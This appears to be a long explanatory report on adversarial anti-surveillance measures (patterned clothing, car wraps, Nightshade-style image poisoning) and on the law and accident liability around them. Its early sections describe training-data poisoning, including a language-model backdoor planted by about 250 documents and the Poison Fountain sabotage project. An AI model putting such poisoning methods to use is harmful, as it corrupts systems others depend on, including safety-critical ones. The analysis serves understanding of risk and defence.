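*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an outsider can put chosen pictures into a large training set. Many of these sets are only lists of web addresses and captions, and developers download the pictures later. When a website's registration lapses, anyone can buy the name and serve different pictures from the same addresses. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. They recommended that the lists include a digital fingerprint of each picture so developers can detect a swap, and the maintainers of six of the ten datasets they studied did this.

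They also tested what an attacker could do with that access. By altering 1,000 pictures in the training data, they made CLIP mislabel one chosen picture in 60% of attempts. This is serious for anyone who relies on CLIP, but the attack was deliberate and targeted a single picture. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023), which proposes a training defence, likewise describes targeted poisoning as changing a model's answer for particular examples. A car sees each pedestrian from hundreds of changing viewpoints, and an attack that works on one photograph wouldn't make it miss people in general.

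In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 documents in a language model's training data could plant a backdoor. The model behaved normally until a trigger phrase appeared in its input, then produced gibberish. The number needed stayed roughly the same for models of very different sizes, even though the larger ones had trained on far more text.

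The 250-document result is compatible with the Nightshade result, in which more clean data required more poison. A trigger phrase hardly ever appears in ordinary text, so clean documents don't teach the model anything different about it, whereas the word "car" appears in huge numbers of clean captions, each of which counteracts the poison. The 250-document result is therefore evidence of a risk from someone who plants a secret trigger and later shows it to the car. It provides little evidence about artists, who have no trigger and no plan to encounter the car.

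Some campaigners do want to cause general damage. Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, gives website owners links to corrupted training data that they can hide in their pages. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes its aim "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of "a huge risk of collateral damage", which could extend beyond chatbots because Waymo uses Gemini. However, the project's data is faulty computer code, so it would be more likely to affect a model's programming than its ability to recognise a pedestrian. The project's stated aim is also sabotage, whereas artists use Nightshade to discourage companies from copying pictures without permission.

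### What a poisoned concept would have to survive

The poison would first have to affect something that matters on the road. A car that has the wrong idea of a dragon is no more dangerous than before. People do matter, and artists draw a great many of them, but people are also among the hardest concepts to poison because the web has so many clean pictures of them. The table applies Nightshade's 2% figure to LAION-Aesthetic, counting pictures whose captions mention a concept or something closely related:

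| Concept | Related pictures | Poisoned pictures needed |
|---|---|---|
| Alien | 72,000 | about 1,400 |
| Dragon | 620,000 | about 12,000 |
| Face | 5.1 million | about 100,000 |
| Portrait | 19.7 million | about 390,000 |

These are rough extrapolations from a much smaller model, and the true numbers could be very different. The poisoned pictures would also work best if they all pushed the model towards the same wrong concept. Shan and colleagues suggest that rights holders could coordinate like this, and mention a shared target for "mermaid". Illustrators have no obvious reason to coordinate to make a model mistake pedestrians for something else.

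Standard filters are a weak defence against poisoned pictures. When Shan and colleagues added 300 poisoned pictures per concept and removed training examples on which a model did unusually badly, an average of 159 of the 300 remained, enough for the attack to succeed. Other standard filters did little better. LightShed has since shown that a purpose-built filter can find nearly all Nightshade pictures, but there is no public record of which developers use one.

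One of those failed filters provides the strongest evidence that Nightshade would not harm a driving model. Shan and colleagues tried an alignment model, which measures how well a caption fits a picture. If the model had read the poisoned dog pictures as cats, it would have scored them as poor matches for their captions. It caught only 47% of them, while wrongly flagging 10% of clean pictures. An automatic captioning model also tended to describe the poisoned pictures correctly. The researchers suggest that image generators depend on fine detail, which Nightshade changes, while alignment models depend more on overall content.

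This result is disappointing for anyone hoping to filter out the poison, but reassuring for road safety. A driving model has to understand a scene, so it probably has more in common with an alignment or captioning model than with an image generator. Poisoning a picture of a dog may therefore affect it little more than adding slight noise would. The evidence comes from a few models available in 2023, and the 47% suggests some effect, so the risk seems lower but can't be ruled out.

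A poisoning method designed to corrupt vision-language models could do more damage than artists' tools. *Shadowcast* (2024) describes one such method, in which a language model rewrites the captions to emphasise the false concept. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes an indirect route, in which an attacker poisons a captioning model and its wrong captions end up in another model's training data. A car company that used a captioning model to label its footage could be exposed in the same way. Both methods require an attacker who sets out to corrupt this kind of model, which artists who use Nightshade don't do.

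Later training on clean data might not remove the poison. Shan and colleagues poisoned a generator with 500 pictures, then trained it on 200,000 random clean ones, and the attack still succeeded 84% of the time. But a random set of that size might include only about 200 pictures of dogs. Driving footage, by contrast, is full of people and vehicles, often with human-checked labels, so training a model on it should correct mistakes about pedestrians much more thoroughly. Nobody seems to have measured this. Mistakes about things that rarely appear in the footage, such as a fallen horse or a carnival float, could last longer, and Waymo wants Gemini's general knowledge for those situations.

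Any remaining error would then have to get through the rest of the system. Gravell writes in *Waymo AI*, a personal summary of the company's account, that Waymo trains smaller models to imitate its large ones and runs the smaller ones in the car. The smaller models could copy a large model's mistake, but a separate safety check examines the driving model's output. Lidar and radar would still detect a solid object even if the vision-language model mislabeled it.

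Finally, testers would have to miss the error. Nightshade makes a model get a concept wrong nearly every time, and a driving model that mistook cars for cows so often would fail in its first hour of simulation. Poisoning many concepts makes the damage even more obvious. After Shan and colleagues attacked 250 concepts in one image generator, it also produced noticeably worse images for unrelated prompts.

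A more limited error could be harder to find. Carmakers missed the problem with reflective strips because none of their test dummies wore them. A model trained on poisoned pictures might similarly make errors only with people who resemble the subjects of those pictures, such as people in elaborate costumes. This is conjecture, but developers could test it cheaply by training two copies of a small driving model, one with Nightshade pictures in its early training data and one with the same pictures unaltered, and comparing how often each misses pedestrians.

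### Classifiers for abuse material and deepfakes

Platforms also use AI to find deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI) and images of child sexual abuse. These systems process uploaded pictures rather than road scenes, so cloaked images are much more likely to reach them. No one appears to have published measurements of how Fawkes, Glaze or Nightshade affects them.

Platforms find known abuse images by comparing a compact fingerprint of each upload with a database of fingerprints. The database is built from confirmed abuse images, so cloaked holiday photos can't contaminate it. Classifiers that look for new abuse images are more exposed, because their developers also need large numbers of harmless pictures for training and may take some of them from the web. Cloaked harmless photos would still be correctly labelled as harmless, though, so a few of them are unlikely to do much damage.

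Deliberate poisoning of such a classifier is a more realistic threat. Carlini and colleagues also attacked a filter for sexual content, which suggests that developers should control the source of training pictures for any filter of this kind. Again, the attacker chose the error, so the attack isn't evidence that privacy tools cause such errors.

Deepfake detectors may be more sensitive, because many of them look for faint traces that editing software leaves in a picture, and a cloak is a similar trace. A detector could mistake a real but cloaked photo for a fake, and the person who tried to protect their face would have trouble proving that the photo was genuine. A detector could also make the opposite error. If most of the cloaked pictures in its training data were real photos, it might learn to treat a cloak as a sign of authenticity, and a forger could add one to a fake. Researchers have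 fooled deepfake detectors with image alterations designed for that purpose, but it is unclear whether an ordinary cloak has either effect.

Some protective perturbations, however, are meant to prevent deepfakes. Anti-DreamBooth is meant to stop people from making fake pictures of a particular person, and PhotoGuard is meant to deter malicious editing. If these tools work even some of the time, they could reduce the number of fakes that a detector has to catch. But tests by Hönig and colleagues suggest that a determined forger would get past Anti-DreamBooth.

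Face cloaks could also make it harder to identify a victim. Investigators might compare an image of an unknown child with public photos. If the child's parents had cloaked every photo they posted, a working cloak would prevent the match, as Fawkes is designed to do. Police can ask a missing child's family for the original photos, but they can't do that when they don't know who the child is. The results from Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that an up-to-date recogniser would often find the match anyway.

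## Is it lawful to hide from machines?

Hiding from machines is mostly lawful, although it depends on what people hide and where. Wearing a patterned shirt that leaves the face visible is probably lawful in the United States, the UK and Germany. Altering a number plate so that cameras can't read it is an offence in many places. The law on car wraps and poisoned pictures is less clear, because lawmakers did not have them in mind and courts have hardly considered them.

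### Why people want to hide

Nobody asks passers-by whether they agree to be on camera. Michigan Public's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) cites a campaign group's count of more than 130,000 AI-powered plate readers on American streets. Schneier (2025), in *Flok License Plate Surveillance*, quotes a lawsuit by Lee Schmidt, a retired veteran in Norfolk, Virginia. The city's 176 Flock cameras logged him 526 times in under five months, although there was no warrant for his arrest.

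Residents often have no say in whether cameras go up, and leaving a database can be difficult. The privacy campaigner Kate Bertash told the EFF, a digital rights group, that the sheriff's department in a rural county of 12,000 people announced its Flock cameras only after installing them. Albert, Penney and colleagues point out in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) that anyone who wanted to opt out of Clearview AI's face search had to send the company a picture of their government ID.

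People also have reason to fear plate-reader errors. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* mentions a Los Angeles police audit in which 32% of the cars Flock cameras flagged as stolen were false positives. The risk to any one driver is much smaller, because most passing cars are never flagged. But the consequences can be severe. The Decoder describes a family who received a $1.9 million settlement after a plate-reader error led police to hold them at gunpoint.

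Swearingen began noRecognition after wanting to attend a protest and feeling uncomfortable about being tracked, according to Cluley's *An "invisible" car?* (2026). *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a guide by the British civil liberties group Liberty, says some protesters cover their faces so that opponents can't identify them and publish their details online. Artists who use Glaze or Nightshade are happy for people to see their pictures, but want to decide whether companies may train on them.

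Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum of New York University gave these practices a common justification in their 2015 book on obfuscation. They define obfuscation as deliberately adding "ambiguous, confusing, or misleading information" to interfere with surveillance (quoted in Slate, 2015). An adversarial shirt fits this definition well because it adds a misleading pattern, while an ordinary mask only withholds information.

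Brunton and Nissenbaum, in *The Fantasy of Opting Out*, start from the claim that people cannot realistically refuse surveillance. Their example is an ordinary city dweller who is on camera in the hallway and lift, and at the cash machine and pedestrian crossing. Avoiding all this would mean giving up much of normal life. They argue that obfuscation gives people who can neither refuse surveillance nor change its rules a way to resist it.

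### The case against hiding

*Hiding in Plain Sight*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists four objections to obfuscation that Brunton and Nissenbaum answer: dishonesty, waste, free riding and data pollution. They concede that obfuscation is a form of lying. The free-riding objection is harder to answer for street cameras. A driver who hides from plate readers still benefits when police use them to find a stolen car, but only because other drivers' plates are still readable.

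*Remain in light*, a review in the journal Radical Philosophy, explains their reply. They borrow John Rawls's principle that we should favour arrangements that do the most for the worst off, and argue that current data practices fail this test. They also draw on Philip Pettit's idea that people are unfree when subject to someone else's arbitrary will, as they are when others control data about them.

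This reply is most convincing when a weak person hides from a powerful data collector and the collector bears the consequences. It is less convincing when the consequences fall on someone equally weak, such as a cyclist struck by a hit-and-run driver who had defeated the nearest plate reader. According to the review in Issues in Science and Technology, the book also understates the downsides. The reply doesn't justify hiding from a car's automatic braking system, which detects pedestrians to protect them.

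The policing argument is that some people hide to get away with crimes. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says some protesters use face coverings to avoid criminal liability. Police could already order people to uncover their faces in certain areas, but someone could obey, walk on and put the mask back on. In defence of protesters, Albert and colleagues note that a face recogniser can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, but this also helps explain why police distrust masks.

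Opponents of surveillance can also use politics. Peikoff (2026), in *A can of spray paint is not an argument*, criticises people who sabotage Flock cameras and notes that cities including Eugene, Knoxville and Los Angeles have cancelled or suspended their Flock contracts. This weakens the claim that people have no choice but to hide. But hiding is much easier to defend than sabotage, since a patterned shirt leaves the camera working for everyone else.

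### Masks and printed shirts

Anti-mask laws in the United States generally apply to covering the face. Georgia's 1951 law, aimed at the Ku Klux Klan, applies to a mask, hood or device that hides any part of the face so as to conceal the wearer's identity. Virginia's applies when someone covers a substantial part of the face with intent to conceal their identity. Weckert's shirt doesn't cover the face, so neither law should apply. noRecognition also sells a patterned neck gaiter, and a wearer who pulled it up over their nose to avoid identification could break either law.

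England and Wales have a broader offence, in force since 29 June 2026. Police can designate an area for up to 24 hours, and extend this to 48, if they reasonably believe a protest there is likely to involve crime. Anyone in the area who wears or uses an item that conceals their own or another person's identity then risks a month in prison, a £1,000 fine or both. The government gives a face covering as an example, but the offence is not limited to face coverings.

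A prosecutor could therefore try to apply it to adversarial clothing, but would probably fail with a shirt like Weckert's. The offence concerns identity, and the shirt interferes with person detection but leaves the wearer's face visible to police officers and anyone who watches the recording. Glasses that defeat face recognition but leave the face recognisable to humans would be a harder case, because a court would have to decide whether hiding an identity only from software counts as concealing it.

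The Act exempts items worn for health, religion or work, but not for privacy. Big Brother Watch's *Crime and Policing Bill Report Stage Briefing* (2026) unsuccessfully urged the House of Lords to add a defence of reasonable excuse. But the Act does give protesters that defence if they are caught with a flare or firework. Liberty warns that the exemptions don't prevent an arrest, so someone in a medical mask may have to prove its purpose afterwards.

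Whether hiding from machines is legal in Germany depends on the occasion and the purpose. The federal assembly law bans people at outdoor public assemblies from dressing in a way that is suited to preventing the authorities from identifying them and is intended to do so. The ban covers a person's whole appearance, so CV Dazzle-style make-up might break it if someone wore it to a demonstration for that purpose. Berlin has its own assembly law with a similar ban. Neither law stops someone from wearing Weckert's shirt through Kottbusser Tor when there is no demonstration, and even at one, the wearer would have a strong defence because their face is visible.

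### Number plates and car wraps

Drivers have much less freedom to hide, because a number plate exists to identify the vehicle. Florida tightened its rules in October 2025. The Florida Legislature's *An act relating to offenses involving motor vehicles* (2025) bans material "onto or around any license plate" that interferes with its legibility or detectability, or with the ability to record it. Breaking this rule had been a traffic infraction and is now a crime. The Act also created separate offences for devices designed to obscure plates:

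| Conduct in Florida | Offence | Longest jail term |
|---|---|---|
| Knowingly putting obscuring material on or around a plate | Second-degree misdemeanour | 60 days |
| Buying or possessing an obscuring device | Second-degree misdemeanour | 60 days |
| Making or selling an obscuring device | First-degree misdemeanour | 1 year |
| Using an obscuring device to help commit a crime or escape arrest for it | Third-degree felony | 5 years |

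This wording probably covers Benn Jordan's sticker, although people can still read the plate through it. According to Carscoops, the repair-rights campaigner Louis Rossmann argues that Florida has criminalised tools that challenge surveillance even when they don't stop a person from identifying the car. The law also raised questions about more ordinary accessories, such as licence-plate frames, on which the state's motor vehicle department sent police extra guidance in December 2025 (Kerner, 2025, *Obscured License Plates*).

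California raised its penalties in 2026. The California DMV's *DMV Highlights New Laws in 2026* lists a $1,000 fine for manufacturing a product that interferes with the visual or electronic reading of a license plate. The fine applies to each item made or sold, according to Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 5201.1*. Drivers also may not alter a plate to avoid "visual or electronic capture".

These laws may or may not apply to a wrap like the one on Swearingen's Toyota. The wrap leaves the plate uncovered, and Cluley writes that it "remains to be seen" whether covering the bodywork might become an offence. In Florida, a prosecutor could argue that the wrap is material "around" the plate that prevents a camera from recording it. The driver could reply that lawmakers meant frames and covers, not paintwork. Criminal courts usually resolve real ambiguity in the defendant's favour. The rule on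 devices fits the wrap's purpose better, but it covers only a "manual, electronic, or mechanical device", which doesn't seem to describe a sheet of printed vinyl.

The version of the wrap that worked would probably be unlawful anyway. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) describes the video Donut Media later released of the test. The Flock camera identified the unwrapped Toyota as a vehicle with a confidence score of over 90%, and Swearingen says it saves a photo only at 75% or above. It still detected the car with the body wrapped, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team covered the windows too. US states restrict how far drivers may darken or obstruct their windows. Covered windows are also a more obvious danger than a pattern that confuses software, because the driver can't see out of the side of the car.

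### Clothing that feeds plate readers false numbers

Bertash, who launched the Adversarial Fashion clothing line in 2019 under the name Kate Rose, took the opposite approach. The clothes display pictures of number plates rather than hiding anything, and a plate reader that films them may record the printed numbers as if they belonged to passing cars. The Parallax's *A hacker's fall fashion line features faux license plates. Here's why* reports that Bertash tested designs on commercially available plate-reading software and had to create a new font because the software ignored commercial plate fonts printed on fabric.

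Laws against obscuring license plates don't fit these clothes well, because a pedestrian has no plate to obscure and the clothes don't cover anyone else's. Tom's Guide's *This Hacker Fools License Plate Readers with Fashion* suggests that a plate reader fooled by the clothing might also miss real plates nearby, which would bring the clothing closer to what these laws prohibit. But Rose's main aim was to add false records. Rose told Vice that the designs introduce "junk data" that could, on a large scale, make the system less useful and more expensive to run.

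False records can harm other people in a way that missing ones don't. If a printed number matched a stolen car, police might look for the car in the wrong place or stop an innocent driver nearby. Rose tried to avoid this by using numbers that already appeared in public datasets, such as those in illustrations and decorations. That lowers the risk for these designs, but anyone can print a neighbour's number on a shirt. Someone who did so to get the neighbour into trouble would have a much weaker claim to be protecting their own privacy.

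### Cloaked and poisoned pictures

Artists in the European Union can refuse permission for companies to train on their work. The EU's 2019 copyright directive allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material, on lawfully accessible works unless the copyright owner reserves this right. For works published online, the reservation should be machine-readable. Research organisations can mine works for scientific research despite a reservation.

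These limits mattered when the German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, which made the LAION-Aesthetic and LAION-400M datasets. A Hamburg court rejected his claim in 2024 because it considered LAION's copying scientific research, and an appeal court upheld the result in 2025. The EU's AI Act also requires companies that make general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting copyright holders' opt-outs. The United States has no equivalent opt-out, and courts there decide case by case whether copying for AI training is fair use.

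A reservation helps an artist object to copying, but it doesn't clearly entitle the artist to damage a model built on the copies. Whether poisoning is a crime depends on computer-misuse law. In 2018, Siva Kumar and colleagues concluded that the main US anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, could plausibly cover some poisoning. Their example was an attack on a medical dataset that changed the doses for a tenth of patients by 359%. A prosecutor could call the poisoned examples "code" the attacker transmitted to damage the model. They thought the same argument could apply to a sticker on a stop sign, since a self-driving car is a computer.

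That argument, taken literally, could make a patterned shirt a hacking tool, because the shirt also sends misleading information to a computer. Siva Kumar and colleagues doubted that courts could apply the statute consistently. They asked when harmless inputs become malicious, and when a model that learns from whatever people give it counts as damaged.

Publishing a poisoned picture on one's own website is harder to prosecute than tampering with a hospital's data, because the artist doesn't break into anything and the developer's software downloads the file. The most relevant part of the US statute requires someone to knowingly transmit something and intentionally cause damage. An artist who uses Nightshade could say the aim was to discourage copying, but a prosecutor could answer that the poison has no effect unless somebody trains on it, so the artist must have expected damage. Fawkes and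 Glaze carry less legal risk because they are not meant to spoil a model for everyone, while Poison Fountain carries more because its declared aim is sabotage.

US computer-crime law has become somewhat narrower since 2018. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggested that a company's terms of service might settle cases where the statute was unclear, since some courts treated a breach of those terms as exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed authorised access only when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse information they may lawfully obtain. In 2022 the Justice Department also told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. Neither change settles whether poisoned pictures are lawful, because the rule against causing damage is separate.

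British law may be stricter about intent, because recklessness about impairing a computer can be enough under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. An artist who merely hoped that nobody would copy the picture would therefore have a weaker defence. The prosecution would still have to show that publishing the picture was an unauthorised act in relation to the developer's computer. No court in either country appears to have ruled on this.

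### What the EU's AI Act restricts

The AI Act restricts the people who run recognition systems but doesn't give anyone a right to evade them. Since February 2025 it has banned untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases, which Fawkes was designed to thwart. It also bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places. This technology matches people to a database by their bodily or behavioural features, usually from a distance. Police may still use it to find certain victims and missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locate suspects in listed serious crimes.

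The ban doesn't cover software that only detects people, which is the kind Weckert's shirt targets, so the Act offers little protection against it. The Act also requires makers of high-risk systems, including permitted forms of remote biometric identification, to guard against adversarial examples and data poisoning where appropriate. A protester could lawfully wear a pattern that the system's maker is legally required to guard against. Albert and colleagues warn that such defences can also help governments suppress dissent.

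### Public duties and private liability

The law tends to forbid hiding where identification serves a defined public duty. According to CalMatters, California's new rules on tinted plate covers specifically protect electronic readers used for law enforcement, tolls and vehicle emissions. Germany bars drivers from covering their faces beyond recognition, which lets police identify them in speed-camera pictures, but it has no such rule for pedestrians. England and Wales restrict concealing one's identity in places where police expect crime at a protest. Florida's ban on interfering with recording fits the pattern less well because it isn't limited to cameras that serve a public purpose.

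Traffic visibility laws protect people from collisions and don't require anyone to be identifiable. Cars need working lights and reflectors, so a wrap that covered them would be unlawful whatever its pattern. Poland requires pedestrians to wear reflective items after dark outside built-up areas. But no general rule appears to require pedestrians to be detectable by a car's software, and the reflective strips that kept some cars from braking automatically would satisfy a law written for human drivers.

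Someone who uses a lawful shirt or wrap could still be liable for an accident. Civil courts usually ask whether a person took reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm, and a driver can fail that test in thick fog while staying under the speed limit. Someone who knew that a wrap made following cars brake late, and drove with it anyway, could also be at fault. But breaking a law doesn't make someone responsible for every accident that follows. A driver with an illegal sticker on the number plate hasn't caused a rear-end collision if the car behind would have braked too late without it.

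## Who is responsible when someone is hurt?

If a car hit someone in anti-surveillance clothing, the driver's insurer would probably pay most of the compensation in most legal systems. The carmaker might share the cost, and the wearer might receive less. No court appears to have decided such a case, so this prediction is based on the ordinary rules for accidents and on rulings about cyclists without helmets and pedestrians in dark clothes.

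Suppose Mia buys a hoodie that a small company advertises as "invisible to AI". She is crossing a street in it at night when the car Leo is driving hits her and breaks her leg. The car has automatic emergency braking (AEB), but its data recorder shows that the system never braked. Leo braked too late. Mia's losses come to 100,000 in the local currency.

### The wearer

Negligence means causing harm by failing to take the care a reasonable person would take. A claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. If Mia's own carelessness contributed to her injury, most courts would reduce her compensation. English lawyers call this contributory negligence, and most American ones call it comparative fault.

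Leo's lawyers would have to prove that a careful person would not have worn the hoodie near traffic, and that wearing it made a difference. The closest rulings concern helmets. In the English High Court case *Smith v Finch* (2009), a speeding motorcyclist had knocked down a cyclist who wasn't wearing one. The judge held that an ordinarily careful cyclist would wear a helmet even on a quiet road, although no law required it. But the motorcyclist couldn't prove that a helmet would have helped. The cyclist's head had probably hit the ground at more than 12 mph, too fast for a helmet to protect it, and no doctor testified about which injuries a helmet would have prevented. The judge therefore didn't reduce the cyclist's damages.

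Germany's Federal Court of Justice set a lower standard for cyclists in 2014. An appeal court had cut a cyclist's compensation by 20% because she wasn't wearing a helmet when a driver opened a car door in front of her. The federal court restored the full amount, in a judgment reproduced by DGUV (2014), an association of accident insurers. It considered what road users generally thought necessary for their own protection at the time of the accident in 2011, when only 11% of cyclists in German towns wore helmets. OLG Nürnberg's *Fahrradhelm und Schmerzensgeld* (2020), a later appeal ruling, took the same view of everyday cycling. The English judge was not persuaded by similar figures, including a 2004 survey in which 9% of men cycling on minor built-up roads wore helmets.

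By analogy, Mia would probably keep her full compensation in Germany, because hardly anyone thinks about automatic brakes when getting dressed. An English judge might expect more of her. A court could regard choosing clothing meant to defeat AI as worse than cycling without a helmet, which only leaves out a protection. But reflective strips can also keep a car's automatic brakes from working, and nobody would call a roadworker careless for wearing them. The effect on the brakes therefore can't be enough by itself to make Mia careless, and much would depend on what she knew.

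Leo's lawyers could test whether the hoodie mattered by driving the same model of car towards a dummy in the hoodie, then towards one in a plain hoodie of similar brightness. If the car hit both, the hoodie made no difference. If it stopped for the plain one, an English court might use the percentages from *Froom v Butcher*, a 1976 ruling on seat belts. The ruling suggested reducing damages by 25% if a belt would have prevented the injury and by 15% if it would have made the injury considerably less severe. Mia would then receive 75,000 or 85,000. The hoodie could justify a larger reduction because it may have helped to cause the collision, whereas failing to wear a seat belt only makes injuries worse.

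In the United States, the effect of Mia's fault would depend on the state. California reduces compensation by the claimant's share of the fault, however large. Texas does the same but pays nothing to a claimant who is more than 50% responsible. Maryland generally pays nothing to a claimant who was at fault at all. If Leo was also careless, Mia would receive these amounts:

| Place | Mia 20% at fault | Mia 60% at fault |
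|---|---|---|
| California, England, Germany | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Texas | 80,000 | 0 |
| Maryland | 0 | 0 |
| France | 100,000 | 100,000 |

French law largely disregards the fault of injured pedestrians. The Badinter law, reproduced in part in mafr.fr's *Loi du 5 juillet 1985* (1985), covers victims of road accidents involving motor vehicles. According to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house, every victim except the driver receives compensation unless their own inexcusable fault was the sole cause of the accident. Children under 16, people over 70 and severely disabled people lose compensation for bodily injury only if they deliberately sought the harm.

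*Civ 2 20 juillet 1987* (1987), a decision of France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, defines an inexcusable fault as a deliberate fault of exceptional gravity that exposes the person, without good reason, to a danger they should have known about. The court held that a pedestrian who ran into the road without taking any precaution had not committed such a fault. In 1995 it reached the same conclusion about a man in dark clothes who stood in the middle of an unlit road, at night and in the rain, to stop a car. Dalloz Étudiant, a legal education site, explains that the exception keeps some individual responsibility for the most blameworthy behaviour. After the 1995 ruling, a French court seems very unlikely to refuse Mia compensation because of a hoodie.

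### The garment seller

Mia could also sue the company that sold the hoodie. Under American product liability law, she could argue that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, or that the company should have warned buyers about such a risk. She would have no claim for a manufacturing defect, because the hoodie was made as intended.

The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024) sets out new EU rules. They apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary of the directive, also titled *Liability for defective products*. Hoodies and cars placed on the market earlier remain under the 1985 directive. Under the new directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person doesn't have to prove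 that anyone was careless.

If the hoodie didn't fool the car, it didn't cause the accident, and the seller owes Mia nothing for her leg. If it did, the seller could argue that it worked as advertised. That argument would probably fail in the EU, because the directive judges a product by its safety rather than its fitness for use. People don't expect a hoodie to stop a car from braking, and a court must consider how the seller presented it. The slogan "invisible to AI" would be evidence that the seller had thought about defeating machines but hadn't considered which machines the hoodie might defeat.

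In an American design-defect claim, Mia would usually need to propose a safer alternative, such as a pattern that fools street cameras but not cars, and she might not find one. A failure-to-warn claim looks easier, because adding a warning to the label would have cost almost nothing. The seller could reply that the risk was speculative because nobody had published a test of such clothing on a production car. That defense would be much weaker after the first such test.

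If the label had clearly and prominently said "Do not wear near traffic", the failure-to-warn claim would probably fail in the United States. The warning wouldn't necessarily excuse a bad design, especially if the seller knew that customers would wear the hoodie in cities, where avoiding traffic is almost impossible. The EU directive is stricter, because a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. In both places, the warning would also weaken Mia's own position, since Leo's lawyers could use it to show that she knew about the danger.

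Winning might not get Mia much money. A company that sells hoodies in runs of 50 may have no insurance for this kind of injury. If the company were based outside the EU, the directive would let a European buyer claim from the importer, but there may be no importer if the buyer ordered directly from abroad.

### The driver

Leo would be the easiest person to claim from, because drivers must look out for pedestrians and normally have to be insured. AEB doesn't reduce that duty, so Leo couldn't defend himself by saying that the car should have braked. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a law firm's guide, explains that with driver-assistance technology, unlike self-driving, the driver remains responsible at all times.

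In cases involving dark clothes, English courts consider what a careful driver would have seen. In *Powell v Phillips* (1972), a car hit a young woman in dark blue clothes who was walking in the road with her back to the traffic. The Court of Appeal assumed that she had broken the Highway Code, the official guidance for road users, but still held the driver entirely responsible.

In the High Court case *Probert v Moore* (2012), a driver hit a 13-year-old girl in dark clothes on an unlit country lane. The driver was doing more than 50 mph and watching the oncoming cars. The judge did not reduce the girl's damages, partly because an ordinary child of that age wouldn't think to borrow a reflective jacket. He also wasn't satisfied that the driver would have noticed one. He left open whether an adult would have been at fault. The Court of Appeal later allowed the driver to challenge the finding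 about the girl's responsibility, according to Gatehouse Chambers' *Pedestrians, contributory negligence and the current state of the law* (2013).

Other pedestrians in dark clothes have received no compensation. Kennedys' *Court reiterates law in relation to road traffic accidents* describes a 2021 ruling against a man who stepped into the road while the lights were green for traffic. In the High Court's *Maina Kumari Rai v Advantage Insurance Company Limited* (2026), a driver turned into a slip road at night and hit a woman crossing it. She and her sister wore dark, non-reflective clothes against an unlit background, and the car's windscreen pillar blocked part of the driver's view. The judge wasn't satisfied that a careful driver should have seen her in time, so she received nothing for a serious brain injury, and her own share of the blame was not a factor in the outcome.

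Clothes can therefore reduce a pedestrian's compensation if wearing them was careless, or remove it altogether if even a careful driver would have missed the pedestrian. An adversarial pattern should rarely remove it altogether. If the hoodie's colours were easy to see under the street lights, Leo should have seen Mia, whatever the car's camera detected. If the hoodie was so dark that a careful human would have missed it too, Mia could lose in England for a reason unrelated to AI.

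In Germany and France, she could recover damages even if Leo had driven perfectly, because the law there holds the keeper of a vehicle or its insurer liable without proof of bad driving.

### The carmaker and its software supplier

Mia could argue that the car was defective because its brakes didn't respond to her. Under the new EU directive, when a product meant to prevent harm fails to do so, courts must take that failure into account. The European Parliament and Council give a smoke alarm as an example, and AEB is a close parallel. But one missed pedestrian doesn't prove a defect, since the public can't expect AEB to detect everyone. Mia also couldn't win just by showing that a Subaru would have stopped, because the existence of a better product isn't enough on its own to prove a defect.

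A roadworker in reflective strips would have a stronger case than Mia, because carmakers know that roadworkers are beside roads at night and the strips are meant to make them safer. No ruling settles whether the public expects AEB to cope with Mia's hoodie. A court might decide that the public doesn't, because the hoodie was meant to defeat detectors. She could reply that it is lawful to wear and that carmakers can easily predict that people will buy such clothing.

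She would also struggle to find out what the software had done. Once Mia has presented a plausible claim, the directive lets a court order the carmaker to disclose evidence, which could include the detector's scores in the seconds before impact, if the car stored them. If the carmaker refused, the court would presume that the car was defective. The court must also presume that the car was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and Mia shows that it is likely. The carmaker could still rebut either presumption.

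If Mia was partly at fault, the court could reduce what the carmaker owed her. The carmaker might also argue that nobody could have discovered the weakness when it sold the car. This defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not on what the company's own engineers knew. Since at least 2020, researchers have publicly shown that printed clothes can fool person detectors. EU countries may also restrict the defence. A carmaker that can update a car's software can't escape liability just because the defect appeared after the sale, for instance through a bad update.

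If internal emails showed that the carmaker had known its brakes missed people in such clothing, Mia wouldn't need them to prove a defect in the EU, but they would make the argument about undiscoverable defects hopeless. They would matter much more in an American negligence claim, because they would show that the company foresaw the harm, and a jury might add punitive damages. A public test can also establish knowledge. After the IIHS tests, Mazda said its engineers were already using the results, and Honda promised to analyse them closely, according to Streetsblog USA's *Alarming Report Shows that Two Auto-Braking Systems Can’t See People*. Both companies would find it hard to claim later that they hadn't known about the problem with reflective strips.

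Knowing about a danger doesn't always oblige a company to remove it. In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that failing to take a precaution is negligent when

B < P × L

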